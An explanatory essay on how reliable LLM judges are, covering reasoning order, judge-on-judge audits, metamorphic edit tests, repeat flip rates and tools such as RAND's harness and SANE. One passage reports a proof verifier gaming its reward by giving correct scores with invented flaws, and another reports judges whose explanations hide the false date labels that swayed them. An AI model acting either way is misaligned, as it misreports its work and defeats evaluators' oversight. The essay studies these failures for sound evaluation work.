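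Suppose a judge grades 100 answers as pass or fail. When it scores first and then explains, it gets 70 verdicts right and its explanations always match its verdicts, so its accuracy is 70% and its consistency is 100%. When it reasons first, it analyses 85 answers correctly, but 10 of its 100 verdicts contradict its analysis. If nine of those contradictions turn a correct analysis into a wrong verdict and one does the reverse, the judge gets 85 − 9 + 1 = 77 verdicts right, making it more accurate but less consistent. A reader who checks the ten contradictions can recover nine correct verdicts, but this check can't find any of the 30 errors from scoring first because their explanations match the verdicts.

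This mechanism doesn't guarantee that score-first output will be consistent. *RTLReviewBench* found 15 answers, including the one on the XNOR circuit, in which a model gave its verdict, worked through the logic and concluded the opposite. All 15 were correct when the reason came first. These contradictions may arise because of the kind of text that follows the verdict. Zhang and colleagues asked for a "brief justification", which is easy to fit to any verdict, whereas tracing a circuit can produce a result that contradicts it.

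Reasoning first does not always improve accuracy, either. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that gave the verdict first, reasoned first, or gave no explanation. Verdict-first output was the most accurate in five of eight settings. It also produced the best trained models in 12 of 16 comparisons, including all eight with the smaller judge, counting one tie. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. Wahi's judge, by contrast, was a proprietary frontier model rating whole repositories, which requires more reasoning than checking one criterion against one answer.

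The labels matter as well. Zhang and colleagues took the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct verdict. Compared with explaining first, giving the verdict first made judges accept more of the items that should pass and also more of those that should fail. If $\pi$ is the share of items that should pass, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{TNR},$$

where TPR is the share of those items that the judge passes and TNR the share of the others that it fails. Raising TPR by four points and lowering TNR by four points improves accuracy whenever more than half the items should pass. A more lenient judge can therefore look more accurate on one dataset and less accurate on another.

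Asking a model to explain its score afterwards can change the score itself. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) found that ChatGPT's ratings agreed better with human ratings when it had to explain them afterwards than when it gave only a number. The explanation didn't exist when the model chose the rating, so the instruction to explain must have caused the difference. An evaluator with a few dozen labelled cases should test both explaining first and rating first, since the published results don't establish which order will be more accurate for a given judge and task.

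### Auditing a judge with a judge

GPT-OSS-120B is itself an LLM judge, and its verdicts on other judges' explanations can be wrong. Suppose a share $c$ of the explanations really do support their verdicts. If the auditor wrongly rejects a share $\alpha$ of these and wrongly accepts a share $\beta$ of the rest, it will report a consistency of

$$\hat{c} = c(1-\alpha) + (1-c)\beta.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for two output formats, the reported difference is the true one multiplied by $1-\alpha-\beta$. An auditor with moderate error rates therefore understates the difference but still ranks the formats correctly. If the error rates differ between formats, the ranking may be wrong. Suppose both formats have a true consistency of 90% and the auditor misses 10% of contradictions in each, but it wrongly rejects 2% of sound true/false pairs and 8% of sound ratings. It will report 89.2%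 consistency for the true/false pairs and 83.8% for the ratings.

Zhang and colleagues used separate instructions to audit ratings and true/false verdicts, so their comparison of the two is open to this error. Their comparison of output orders is safer because it used the same instructions. They do not report checking the auditor against human readers. The auditor was also one of the three models that supplied the accuracy labels, so its mistakes could affect both measures.

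The controls from the previous section can also test an auditor. A person confirms that 50 explanations support their true/false verdicts, and a script copies each pair with the verdict reversed. The auditor should accept the originals and reject the copies. The test works without knowing which verdicts were correct, because reversing a verdict that its explanation supports creates a contradiction either way. These contradictions are blatant, though, so a good result doesn't show that the auditor will catch subtle ones.

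An auditor also has an easier job than the judge. *AdvancedMathBench* tells its auditor not to re-grade the proof independently but to compare the verifier's output with expert annotations. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, argue that checking whether a reported flaw exists is easier than finding flaws from scratch. They were training a verifier that lists the flaws in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first the reward depended only on the format and the score, so the verifier could earn full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. They therefore had mathematicians rate the verifier's analyses, trained an auditor on those ratings, and multiplied its score into the reward:

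$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The quality figures come from the same auditor whose approval was used to train the verifier, so some of the increase may reflect the auditor's biases.

Later, Shao and colleagues used the auditor to label new proofs without human annotators. A report of a flaw counted only if most of several audits confirmed it, and a proof received a low score only if enough confirmed reports agreed on that score. They discarded proofs that remained unclear or sent them to experts. Spot checks found that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment. These checks and the mathematicians' original ratings tie the labels to human judgment, which another layer of models would not do.

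Repeating the audit helps only with random errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that taking several votes from one judge improved its results, but more votes could not correct the judge's consistent errors. Wahi's rule that mechanical checks are final is useful here too. If a quotation doesn't exist or a total is wrong, the pair fails whatever the auditor concludes.

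### Do the stated reasons reflect the computation?

An explanation can fit its verdict without reflecting how the judge reached it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) showed this by falsely dating one answer in each pair to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapping the dates without changing the answers. The swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points on a set of factual questions, and how often Claude 3 Haiku did so by 71 points on creative writing. Neither model's explanations mentioned the dates.

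Two open models mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of their explanations on the factual questions, but the labels still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. A consistency audit would miss most of this effect because the explanation can agree with the verdict without mentioning the date, as when a judge prefers the answer labelled 2025 and praises its clarity.

The judges in this experiment are now old, and each condition had only 100 pairs. The output format also put the choice before the reason, the order most likely to produce explanations that justify a choice already made. The experiment doesn't show how often judges that reason first would have mentioned the labels.

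A judge can also give similar reasons for different scores. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4 rated 25 sets of flawed dialogues. Its mean score was 5.34 when the reasons came first and 3.26 when the score came first, although the reasons were similar. An auditor that accepts any reasonable match between reasons and score would pass both. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) looks for the cause inside the model. It hypothesizes that a shared set of components evaluates the content and a separate set, specific to the requested format, turns the evaluation into an answer. If so, a judge's reasons could describe the evaluation fairly even when the output stage produces the wrong score.

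In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), five small open models compared two summaries, first without labels and then with false labels about which one a language model had written. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed substantially. The reported size of the change, 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, is hard to take literally, though the change itself is easier to believe. By the paper's formula, $(1-\cos)/2$, those figures imply a cosine similarity of about −0.5 to −0.6, which means that the vectors for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts were more opposite than alike.

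As a remedy, Tapwal and colleagues had the judge write notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, before it gave any score. The software then locked the notes, and the judge had to derive its scores from them alone. When the researchers replaced the false labels with the true ones, ordinary judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, while judges with locked notes changed 5% to 22%. Part of this difference may come from how often the judges with locked notes declared ties, since a judge that nearly always declares a tie will rarely change its verdict. Without labels, they called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties. A tie was the right answer for most of the pairs, which were paraphrases of the same summary.

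## Edits that should and should not change a verdict

A judge's explanation can omit something that influenced the verdict, such as a false date, but editing the case and asking for a second verdict can reveal the influence. Such tests need both invariance relations, where a harmless edit must not change the verdict, and directional relations, where a substantive edit must change it.

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a sentence claims more than its evidence supports. The evidence is one small trial in adults, and the sentence is "The drug may reduce fever in adults." The judge should pass this sentence, and should still pass it in bold type, but should fail it if "adults" becomes "all patients". A judge that passes all three versions may be ignoring the claim, while one that passes only the original may be reacting to any change at all. The test needs both edits because each can expose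 only one of these faults.

### A catalogue of edits

| Edit | Example | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Add blank lines, extra spaces, indentation or bold type | Stay the same |
| Paraphrase | Reword the answer, or the judge's instructions, with the same meaning | Stay the same |
| Length at equal content | Expand or compress the answer without changing its facts | Stay the same |
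| Translation | Put the question and the answer into Hindi | Stay the same |
| Reversed question | Ask "Does it contain errors?" instead of "Is it accurate?" | Swap "yes" and "no", with the same meaning |
| Inverted answer | Rewrite a good answer so that it breaks the rubric | Change |
| Inserted error | Put a wrong figure into a correct calculation | Get worse |
| Wider claim | Replace "adults" with "all patients" | Get worse |
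| Stronger claim | Replace "may reduce" with "reduces" | Get worse |

Swapping the order of two answers is another common invariance edit.

Whether an edit is harmless depends on the criterion. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues call an edit $T$ construct-preserving for a criterion $c$ if the correct verdict $y^*$ is the same before and after it:

$$y^*(Tx, c) = y^*(x, c) \quad \text{for every case } x.$$

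Making a response more formal should not change a verdict on its accuracy, but it may reasonably change a verdict on its friendliness. The size of an edit doesn't determine whether the verdict should change, since two words can make a sound claim unsound and a complete rewrite may leave it sound.

Researchers sometimes classify the same kind of edit differently. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) counted a more cautious version of the same advice as a harmless rewording. Chen and colleagues treat removing a hedge as a real change. Hedges clearly matter in their study because their criterion was whether a claim fits its evidence. But one criterion in the safety study was whether an answer gives enough warnings, so a judge could reasonably respond to extra caution there too.

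### How often a judge disagrees with itself

Some verdicts change even when nothing has been edited. Haldar and Hockenmaier (*Rating Roulette*, 2025) ran three open models as judges, three times each on identical inputs. One task was MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie. The most consistent model there, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. On average, any two of its runs therefore disagreed on at least a quarter of the cases.

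One remedy is to switch off random sampling, in which a model picks each next word partly by chance. On a task about the factual consistency of summaries, this lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with an average single run. Haldar and Hockenmaier see this as a trade-off between steadiness and accuracy, but the losses are no larger than the normal variation between runs. A majority vote over three runs worked better, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

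Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, called two OpenAI models fifty times on each of 29 pairs of answers. On average, 13.6% of the calls went against the most common verdict for that pair. Two gradings of the same pair disagree more often than that. If a share $m$ of calls goes against the majority on a case with two possible verdicts, two calls disagree with probability $2m(1-m)$, which is 24% for $m = 14\%$. The instability varied widely between pairs. The median pair had 4% or 6% of calls against the majority, depending on the judge, but more than a quarter of the pairs had over 20%.

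With the temperature (the setting that controls sampling) at zero, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's hardware and software. But the protocol randomised the order of the two answers between calls, so even a perfectly repeatable judge would flip if it favoured the first answer. Yagubyan also chose answers of similar quality, so these rates probably overstate the noise on easier comparisons.

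No single baseline flip rate works for every judge. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% to 0.24% of its verdicts on repeated calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same infrastructure, flipped 5% to 10%. A 6% flip rate in a reformatting test would therefore be a concern for Haiku but normal for Sonnet. Evaluators have to measure how often their own judge flips on repeated calls, preferably on the same cases they plan to edit.

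### A paired test on 200 answers

Suppose a judge grades 200 answers as pass or fail, grades the same file again, and then grades it a third time after the evaluator reformats every answer. Compared with the first grading, 16 verdicts (8%) flip on the rerun and 30 (15%) flip after reformatting. The evaluator can therefore attribute only about 7 of the 15 percentage points to reformatting.

To see whether chance could explain those 7 points, the evaluator needs a test for paired data, because both counts come from the same answers. McNemar's test, which the earlier comparison of judge models used, is suitable. It requires knowing which answers flipped. Suppose six flipped both times.

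| | Flipped after reformatting | Did not flip after reformatting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped on rerun | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Did not flip on rerun | 24 | 160 | 184 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

Only the 34 answers that flipped exactly once can separate the edit from chance. If reformatting had no effect, the second and third gradings would be interchangeable, and each of these answers would be equally likely to flip in either one. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 24 is then

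$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{34}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{34} \approx 0.024.$$

So reformatting probably affects this judge, though the 95% interval for the extra flips is wide, from about 1 to 13 points. The totals of 16 and 30 are not enough to reach this conclusion, because $p$ also depends on how many answers flipped both times. If none had, the split would be 16 to 30 and $p$ would be 0.054. If ten had, the split would be 6 to 20 and $p$ would be 0.009. A pipeline that saves only flip rates therefore can't run the test.

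This comparison also misses some effects, because a new layout can change the judge's behaviour and still produce fewer flips than a rerun. Let $p$ now be the probability that the judge passes an answer in its original layout and $q$ the probability in the new one. If $p = 0.8$ and $q = 1$, the verdict flips with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ on a rerun, but only 20% after reformatting.

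Grading the reformatted answers twice as well solves this. The evaluator takes the disagreement between the two layouts and subtracts the average disagreement within each layout:

$$\big[p(1-q) + q(1-p)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2.$$

The result is zero only if $p = q$. In the example it is 20% − 16% = 4%. Squaring also makes moderate effects look small. An edit that moves the pass probability from 60% to 40% adds only 4 percentage points of disagreement, even though it reverses the judge's usual verdict.

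### RAND's harness and its baseline

The Judge Reliability Harness, from Dev and colleagues at RAND, generates edits from an evaluator's own data and lets a person accept, correct or reject each one. Its tests cover layout, paraphrase, length and inverted answers. It also submits identical copies and, for graded scales, generates new answers meant to earn each possible mark. Dev and colleagues tested it on four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

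Of their four benchmarks, only AgentHarm involves edited trajectories; the other three consist of single answers. PERSUADE contains school essays, which the judge marks from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS concern harmful requests, with FORTRESS focused on national security, and the judge mostly answers yes or no. The table shows how often the verdict matched the expected label, averaged over the four judges. The three numbered layout tests are assumed to follow the order in which the paper describes them.

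| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Blank lines | 35.0% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Spaces within lines | 52.5% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Indentation | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | not reported | 72.5% |
| Inverted answer | not run | 63.3% | 50.0% |

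Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more damage than wording changes. That fits the results on the essays and HarmBench, but on FORTRESS the paraphrase tests scored lower than every layout test. The scores also measure agreement with the expected mark rather than consistency, so a judge that gives an essay a 3 every time, when the expected mark is 4, would fail all the invariance tests without ever changing its verdict.

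The row for identical copies is therefore the fairest baseline. On HarmBench, the three layout tests averaged 56%, against 68% for identical copies. On FORTRESS, the figures were 78% and 83%. On the essays, the layout tests averaged 42.5%, slightly better than identical copies. The essay scores are therefore low mainly because the judges struggled to give the exact score on a six-point scale, where a near miss counts as a failure.

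The error sizes are somewhat better evidence that layout matters for essays. After changes to the blank lines, Gemini's marks were on average 1.3 points from the expected mark, compared with 0.4 on identical copies. Claude's error rose from 0.9 to 1.7 points and GPT-4o's from 0.9 to 1.2, while Llama's barely changed. The other two layout tests showed no such pattern.

All these figures come from very few cases. Dev and colleagues used ten samples per test to save money and keep manual review manageable, so one essay moves a judge's score by ten points, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 16 points. HarmBench seems to have had 15 samples, since judges' scores on its edited answers are multiples of one fifteenth. Averaging over four judges helps less than it seems to, because all four graded the same items. Dev and colleagues suggest that Llama 4 Maverick is the most reliable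 judge, at a small fraction of the others' cost. That suggestion is worth testing on a few hundred cases.

On FORTRESS, the judges gave the expected verdict for only half of the answers that GPT-4o mini had rewritten to reverse the label, and the worst judge did so for 30%. Some of those rewrites may have failed to reverse the label, although the human reviewers found none that needed correcting. On FBI, an earlier benchmark that Dev and colleagues cite, judges also often missed the drop in quality caused by planted errors of fact and reasoning.

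### Rewording the judge's instructions

A judge's own prompt is also open to editing. *JudgeSense* leaves the answer alone and rewords the question. For example, one version asks "Is this statement factually correct?" and the other asks "Is the following statement accurate?" It has 880 items with human labels, and its design calls for four verdicts on each, two per wording. If $\text{JSS}_{\text{para}}$ is the share of items on which the verdicts for two wordings agree, and $\text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$ the share on which verdicts for the same wording agree, the effect of rewording is

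$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}.$$

This is the same subtraction as in the example above, but it uses agreement instead of disagreement. Across the judges whose repeat agreement was high enough to interpret, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points when they rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The drop was 5.7 points for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses, and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages.

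Much of the difference comes from the scale. When the researchers merged the coherence ratings into "4 or 5" and "3 or lower", the loss shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 points. A five-point scale has more boundaries where a rating can change, and most of the changed ratings moved by only one point. The same problem probably affected RAND's essay results. A judge's underlying assessment isn't necessarily steadier with a two-way verdict, which can hide a drop in confidence that a finer scale would record.

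The evidence is strongest for coherence and factual accuracy. The 25 judges came from only eight vendors, and models from the same vendor tend to behave similarly, so *JudgeSense* also treats each vendor as a single cluster. In that analysis, only these two tasks show a loss clearly greater than two points, the smallest effect the researchers considered meaningful. They set that threshold after seeing the first judge's results, but coherence would pass a much stricter one. A bigger model does not guarantee steadier verdicts, since the largest of three Qwen3 models was no steadier overall than the middle one.

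A noisy judge can look less sensitive to wording than it is. *JudgeSense* ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and inside an agent harness that submitted items in batches of fifty. On coherence, repeat agreement fell from 99.8% to 68.4% in the harness, and agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The measured effect of rewording therefore dropped from 20.6 to 12.4 points, even though both kinds of agreement had worsened. For this reason, *JudgeSense* doesn't interpret results where repeat agreement is below 90%. Evaluators should apply the same caution to the paired test, where flips beyond the baseline count against a judge but a lack of them means little if the baseline is high.

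Refusals need separate treatment too. One Claude Sonnet model declined about a quarter of the calls on the relevance task, which uses passages about COVID-19. Counting refusals as changed verdicts would exaggerate the effect of wording, while dropping them without saying so would hide the gaps in coverage of sensitive topics. *JudgeSense* excludes refusals from the agreement rate and reports them alongside it.

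The first version of the benchmark, which the researchers withdrew after review, had several defects, including a reversed question. One template asked whether a response contained factual errors, while the others asked whether it was accurate. A judge that considered the response accurate therefore had to answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the rest. The scoring script compared these words and recorded a contradiction. The apparent flip rate was nearly identical for every judge, which suggested a fault in the test, since real instability varies between models.

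A correct test of reversed questions would translate the answers to the original and reversed versions into a common form before comparing them. The current release includes code for this but no reversed questions, so it provides no evidence on how judges handle them. A judge that failed such a test might have misread the negation, which is a different weakness from sensitivity to wording.

### Translated safety judgments

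Translating a response should not change its safety verdict, even though it changes every word. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 356 English questions, with answers from GPT-4o mini, into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Of the questions, 300 concerned automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 concerned violence and similar harms. Six judges then answered yes or no on six criteria, such as whether the response was safe, whether it was helpful and whether it gave warnings.

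On the advice questions, a judge's safety verdicts usually matched across languages, but the match rate can be misleading. If a judge calls 99% of responses safe, two verdicts picked at random will agree about 98% of the time. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore also report Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

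Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The safety verdicts of Cohere's Command-A matched 98.7% of the time, yet its alpha was 0.09. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched only 80.0% of the time, but its alpha was 0.58 because it used both labels often. GPT-4o mini's verdicts matched 100% of the time, but its alpha is undefined because it gave every response the same label.

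The match rate shows how many verdicts translation would flip, which is few for most of these judges. A low alpha is a sign that the data contained too little variety to test the judge properly. On the violent questions, where the labels varied more, alpha for safety ranged from 0.37 to 0.80.

Some of the flips probably weren't caused by the judges. Machine translation can lose a warning or a shade of meaning, and the researchers did not systematically check the translations. They also ran the judges at default temperature and did not report how often a judge gives the same verdict when rerun on the same input, so the share of flips due to chance is unknown. Their table of agreement between judges has identical entries for French and Farsi on all six criteria for the advice questions, which looks like a copying error. The best evidence for a real problem is a case they examined by hand, in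 which Gemini 2.5 Flash marked a Hindi response unsafe because it lacked warnings but marked the English original safe, even though it lacked them too.

### Invariance and sensitivity as a pair

GPT-4o mini's perfect record on the translated advice gives no hint of whether it would notice a response that really was unsafe. Chen and colleagues measure both abilities. Let $T_I$ be the set of edits that preserve the correct verdict and $T_C$ the set of edits that change it. For a judge $J$ and a randomly chosen case and edit,

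$$S = \Pr_{T \in T_I}[J(x) = J(Tx)], \qquad R = \Pr_{T \in T_C}[J(x) \neq J(Tx)].$$

These are the steadiness and sensitivity introduced earlier, and Chen and colleagues call $S$ invariance. Four imaginary judges mark out the possibilities.

| Judge | $S$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same verdict | 1 | 0 |
| Changes its verdict after any edit | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a fair coin for each verdict | 0.5 | 0.5 |
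| Is right about every case | 1 | 1 |

Neither $S$ nor $R$ limits the other. No edit is both harmless and substantive, so one can define a judge that keeps its verdict with probability $s$ after a harmless edit and changes it with probability $r$ after a substantive one. That judge has $S = s$ and $R = r$, for any two values between 0 and 1. The construction is artificial because the judge has to distinguish the two kinds of edit, and the two numbers may well be related in real judges. But it shows that evidence of invariance, however strong, does not logically imply sensitivity.

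Chen and colleagues argue that no single score can replace the pair, because an average gives 0.5 both to the judge that never changes its verdict and to the one that always does. That rules out the plain average but not every single score. For example, $S + R - 1$ is 0 for the first three judges in the table and 1 for the last. It equals $R - (1 - S)$, the flip rate after substantive edits minus the flip rate after harmless ones, so chance flips common to both kinds of edit cancel out. Reporting the two numbers separately is still more informative, because a judge that misses errors and a judge that flips needlessly need different repairs.

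### Seven judges and 342 edited claims

Chen and colleagues measured the pair on scientific sentences, asking whether each claimed more than its evidence supported. One model wrote the edits, a model from another family checked them, and the judges came from neither family. Three human annotators made the most important decision. They saw each sentence and its edit without knowing which was which, and said which, if either, went beyond the evidence. If a model had decided this, the judges might have shared its mistakes, and the test would have missed them.

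The annotators labelled 478 pairs, and any two annotators agreed on 85% of them on average. The researchers kept 246 substantive edits and 96 harmless ones, but had to discard every length-only edit. Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", asserted something new. Even after a filter removed most of these phrases, one annotator still felt that a more precise description changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. "Length at equal content" may therefore be less well defined than the tests in RAND's harness assume.

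The seven judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 3.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-4.7 Flash, Nemotron 3 Nano and Llama 4 Scout. Each graded the sentences on a scale, and the researchers chose the cut-off between pass and fail so that $S$ was at least 0.90 for every judge. On average, the judges changed their verdict after about 5% of the harmless edits (invariance 0.945) and 32% of the substantive ones (sensitivity 0.319). Haiku was the most sensitive, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the least, at 0.093.

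The high invariance partly results from the chosen cut-offs, and different ones would have traded some of it for sensitivity. The low sensitivity is the main finding, since judges tuned to ignore harmless edits also ignored two-thirds of the edits that made a claim unsound. As defined, $R$ counts any change of verdict, including one in the wrong direction, so the share of correct reactions may be even lower. However, all seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones might do better.

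The substantive edits either widen a claim's *scope*, the range of situations it covers, or raise its *strength*, how firmly the writer asserts it.

| Edit | Group | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Present one observation as a general fact | Scope | 35.8% |
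| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Drop the conditions of the observation | Strength | 37.9% |
| Add a word such as "substantially" | Strength | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge such as "may" | Strength | 21.0% |

Average sensitivity was 0.383 for edits to scope and 0.262 for edits to strength, a gap of 0.121 with a 95% interval of 0.052 to 0.189. All seven judges were more sensitive to scope, though the gap for Llama 4 Scout was only 0.003. Sentence length doesn't explain the whole gap. Edits to scope tended to lengthen the sentence and edits to strength tended to shorten it, but the gap was 0.149 among edits that lengthened the sentence and 0.073 among edits that shortened it.

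The division of edits into scope and strength is less well supported than the gap. Judges noticed dropped conditions more often than they noticed two of the four scope edits. Chen and colleagues' grouping accounts for 40% of the variation between the seven edits, while another grouping that they tried afterwards accounts for 50%. The individual rows are more useful in practice than the averages. If a model trained on such a judge's scores removed its hedges, the verdict would stay the same about four times in five.

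The section on the experiment about pressure to be accurate marks the effects on scope and strength as "not measured", but the abstract already reports that the two effects are opposite. Opposite effects would explain why telling a model to be accurate can make it overgeneralise more.

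## Deciding whether a consistency test is itself valid

A metamorphic test based on a mistaken expectation flags a judge whose verdicts are correct. Ludwick and Hsiao give two more examples of how the right expectation depends on the criterion. Adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage. Tidier formatting should not affect a summary's score for faithfulness to its source but may affect its score for professionalism.

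Suppose a summary reads "The council approved the budget", and a test adds "which closes two libraries". A concision judge lowers its score from 5 to 4, and a coverage judge raises its score from 3 to 4. If the test requires scores to stay the same when a summary gets longer, it reports two faults, although both judges applied their criteria correctly.

One safeguard is to state when each type of edit applies. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) does this in a workbench for auditing judges. In one audit, a planning model left out the length tests because the rubric rewarded depth. It kept a test that reorders the rubric without changing its content. Reordering changed 15.9% of the judge's verdicts, compared with 4.0% when the judge was called again with nothing edited.

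### Three conditions for a valid test

Ludwick and Hsiao built SANE, a tool that uses a model to write tests for a judge based on the judge's instructions, code and sample inputs. A *recipe* describes an edit and its expected effect. A *case* applies a recipe to an actual text, and it is valid only if three conditions hold.

| Condition | What must be true | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment ($A$) | The expected effect fits the judge's purpose | A concision judge must ignore added detail |
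| Realisation ($Z$) | The edited text makes the intended change | A "paraphrase" drops a warning |
| Applicability ($I$) | The expected effect follows in this case | The score must fall, but the answer already has the lowest mark |

Applicability is the easiest condition to overlook. Hassell and colleagues run no directional tests on judges that choose between two answers, because making one answer worse need not reverse the choice. The damaged answer may still be the better one, or the judge may already have preferred the other.

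If $J$ means that all three conditions hold, the probability that a randomly chosen case is valid is

$$\Pr(J) = \Pr(A)\,\Pr(Z \mid A)\,\Pr(I \mid A, Z).$$

Each factor is the success rate among cases that met the earlier conditions, so the conditions don't need to be independent. With factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is about 0.65, so about a third of the tests are invalid even though each success rate is fairly good.

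About a third of the alarms would then rest on invalid tests, but only if valid and invalid tests raise alarms equally often. Let $j$ be the share of valid tests, $v$ the share of valid tests that raise an alarm, and $w$ the share of invalid tests that do. The share of alarms that rest on invalid tests is

$$\frac{(1-j)\,w}{j\,v + (1-j)\,w}.$$

Suppose 65% of the tests are valid ($j = 0.65$), and a good judge fails 10% of the valid tests and half of the invalid ones. Then 73% of the failures come from invalid tests. That share grows as the judge improves, and a perfect judge fails only invalid tests.

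### How SANE writes a test

SANE starts from six general requirements, explained here in the ordinary senses of their names. Monotonicity means that more of a quality should not lower its score, and subadditivity means that two changes together should not have more effect than the sum of their separate effects. Repeatability means that the same input should get the same score, and robustness means that irrelevant edits should not change it. Dynamic range means that scores should spread across the scale, and calibration means that they should correspond to the levels they are meant to express. The model lists the abilities that a particular judge needs, then works out what the requirements imply for each ability.

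For a toxicity judge, one of those abilities was recognising insults that contain no profanity. Applying monotonicity, the model took a neutral summary about a neighbourhood energy programme and added a sentence that likened a residents' association to a daycare room and recommended sending it large print with pictures. The test requires

$$s_{\text{after}} \ge s_{\text{before}} - \varepsilon,$$

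where $s$ is the toxicity score and $\varepsilon$ allows for random variation.

This test meets all three conditions, but it is one of the weak directional relations mentioned earlier, because a judge can pass it by missing the insult and scoring both texts 0. A valid test won't wrongly flag a sound judge, but it can still miss a bad one.

### SANE against RAND's harness

Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with RAND's Judge Reliability Harness, which applies a fixed set of recipes to every judge. They used five judges, one each for faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Claude Opus 5 wrote the tests for both tools from the same 1,200 examples, without human review. For each recipe that fitted the judge, a panel checked ten cases. A recipe and its cases form a *test family*, which counts as validated if at least six of the ten cases are valid.

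| | SANE | RAND's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate recipes, counted separately for each judge | 133 | 35 |
| Recipes that fit the judge | 108 | 25 |
| Cases from those recipes that make the intended change | 70.8% | 86.0% |
| Of those, cases where the expected effect applies | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Valid cases overall | 56.8% | 60.6% |
| Validated families | 77 | 21 |
| Validated families that found a fault | 31 | 10 |
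| Families with all ten cases valid | 22 | 14 |
| Those families that found a fault | 8 | 7 |

The paper's main comparison is 108 suitable recipes for SANE against 7 for the harness, but it counts each of the harness's recipes once, however many judges it suits. When recipes are counted separately for each judge, the figures are 108 and 25. SANE's tests are no more likely to be valid, but it has 3.7 times as many validated families because it proposes more recipes. Its lead in families that found a fault nearly disappears when all ten cases must be valid.

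SANE's breadth is still useful, since it found faults in all five judges, whereas the harness found none in the judges of professionalism and toxicity. However, a family counts as having found a fault after a single violation. If 5% of the cases the panel accepts are invalid, a family with eight accepted cases has a 34% chance of containing at least one invalid case.

The best evidence for SANE comes from human labels. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judge models by how often they passed the faithfulness tests, and again by how well their scores separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in FaithBench, a human-labelled dataset. The rank correlation was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for the harness. The ranking excluded the model that wrote the tests and the model that validated them.

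With only 11 models, the usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.5 to 0.96 for SANE and −0.5 to 0.7 for the harness. The harness had only 55 valid faithfulness cases, compared with SANE's 165, so its pass rates were noisier. The result supports SANE's faithfulness tests as a group, but it doesn't show that any particular alarm is right. Nobody ran the same comparison for the other four criteria.

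### False alarms from relations that people chose

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from published research, rather than asking a model to invent them, and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. (Ludwick and Hsiao cite this as 38 relations on four models.) Of about 560,000 tests, 18% found violations, and the rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

Three of the researchers then divided 967 of the violations among themselves, checked them by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. This figure isn't comparable with SANE's 56.8%, which is the share of tests that are valid before any judge has run, not the share of violations that are real faults. The 62% also gives equal weight to every combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all the violations could be different.

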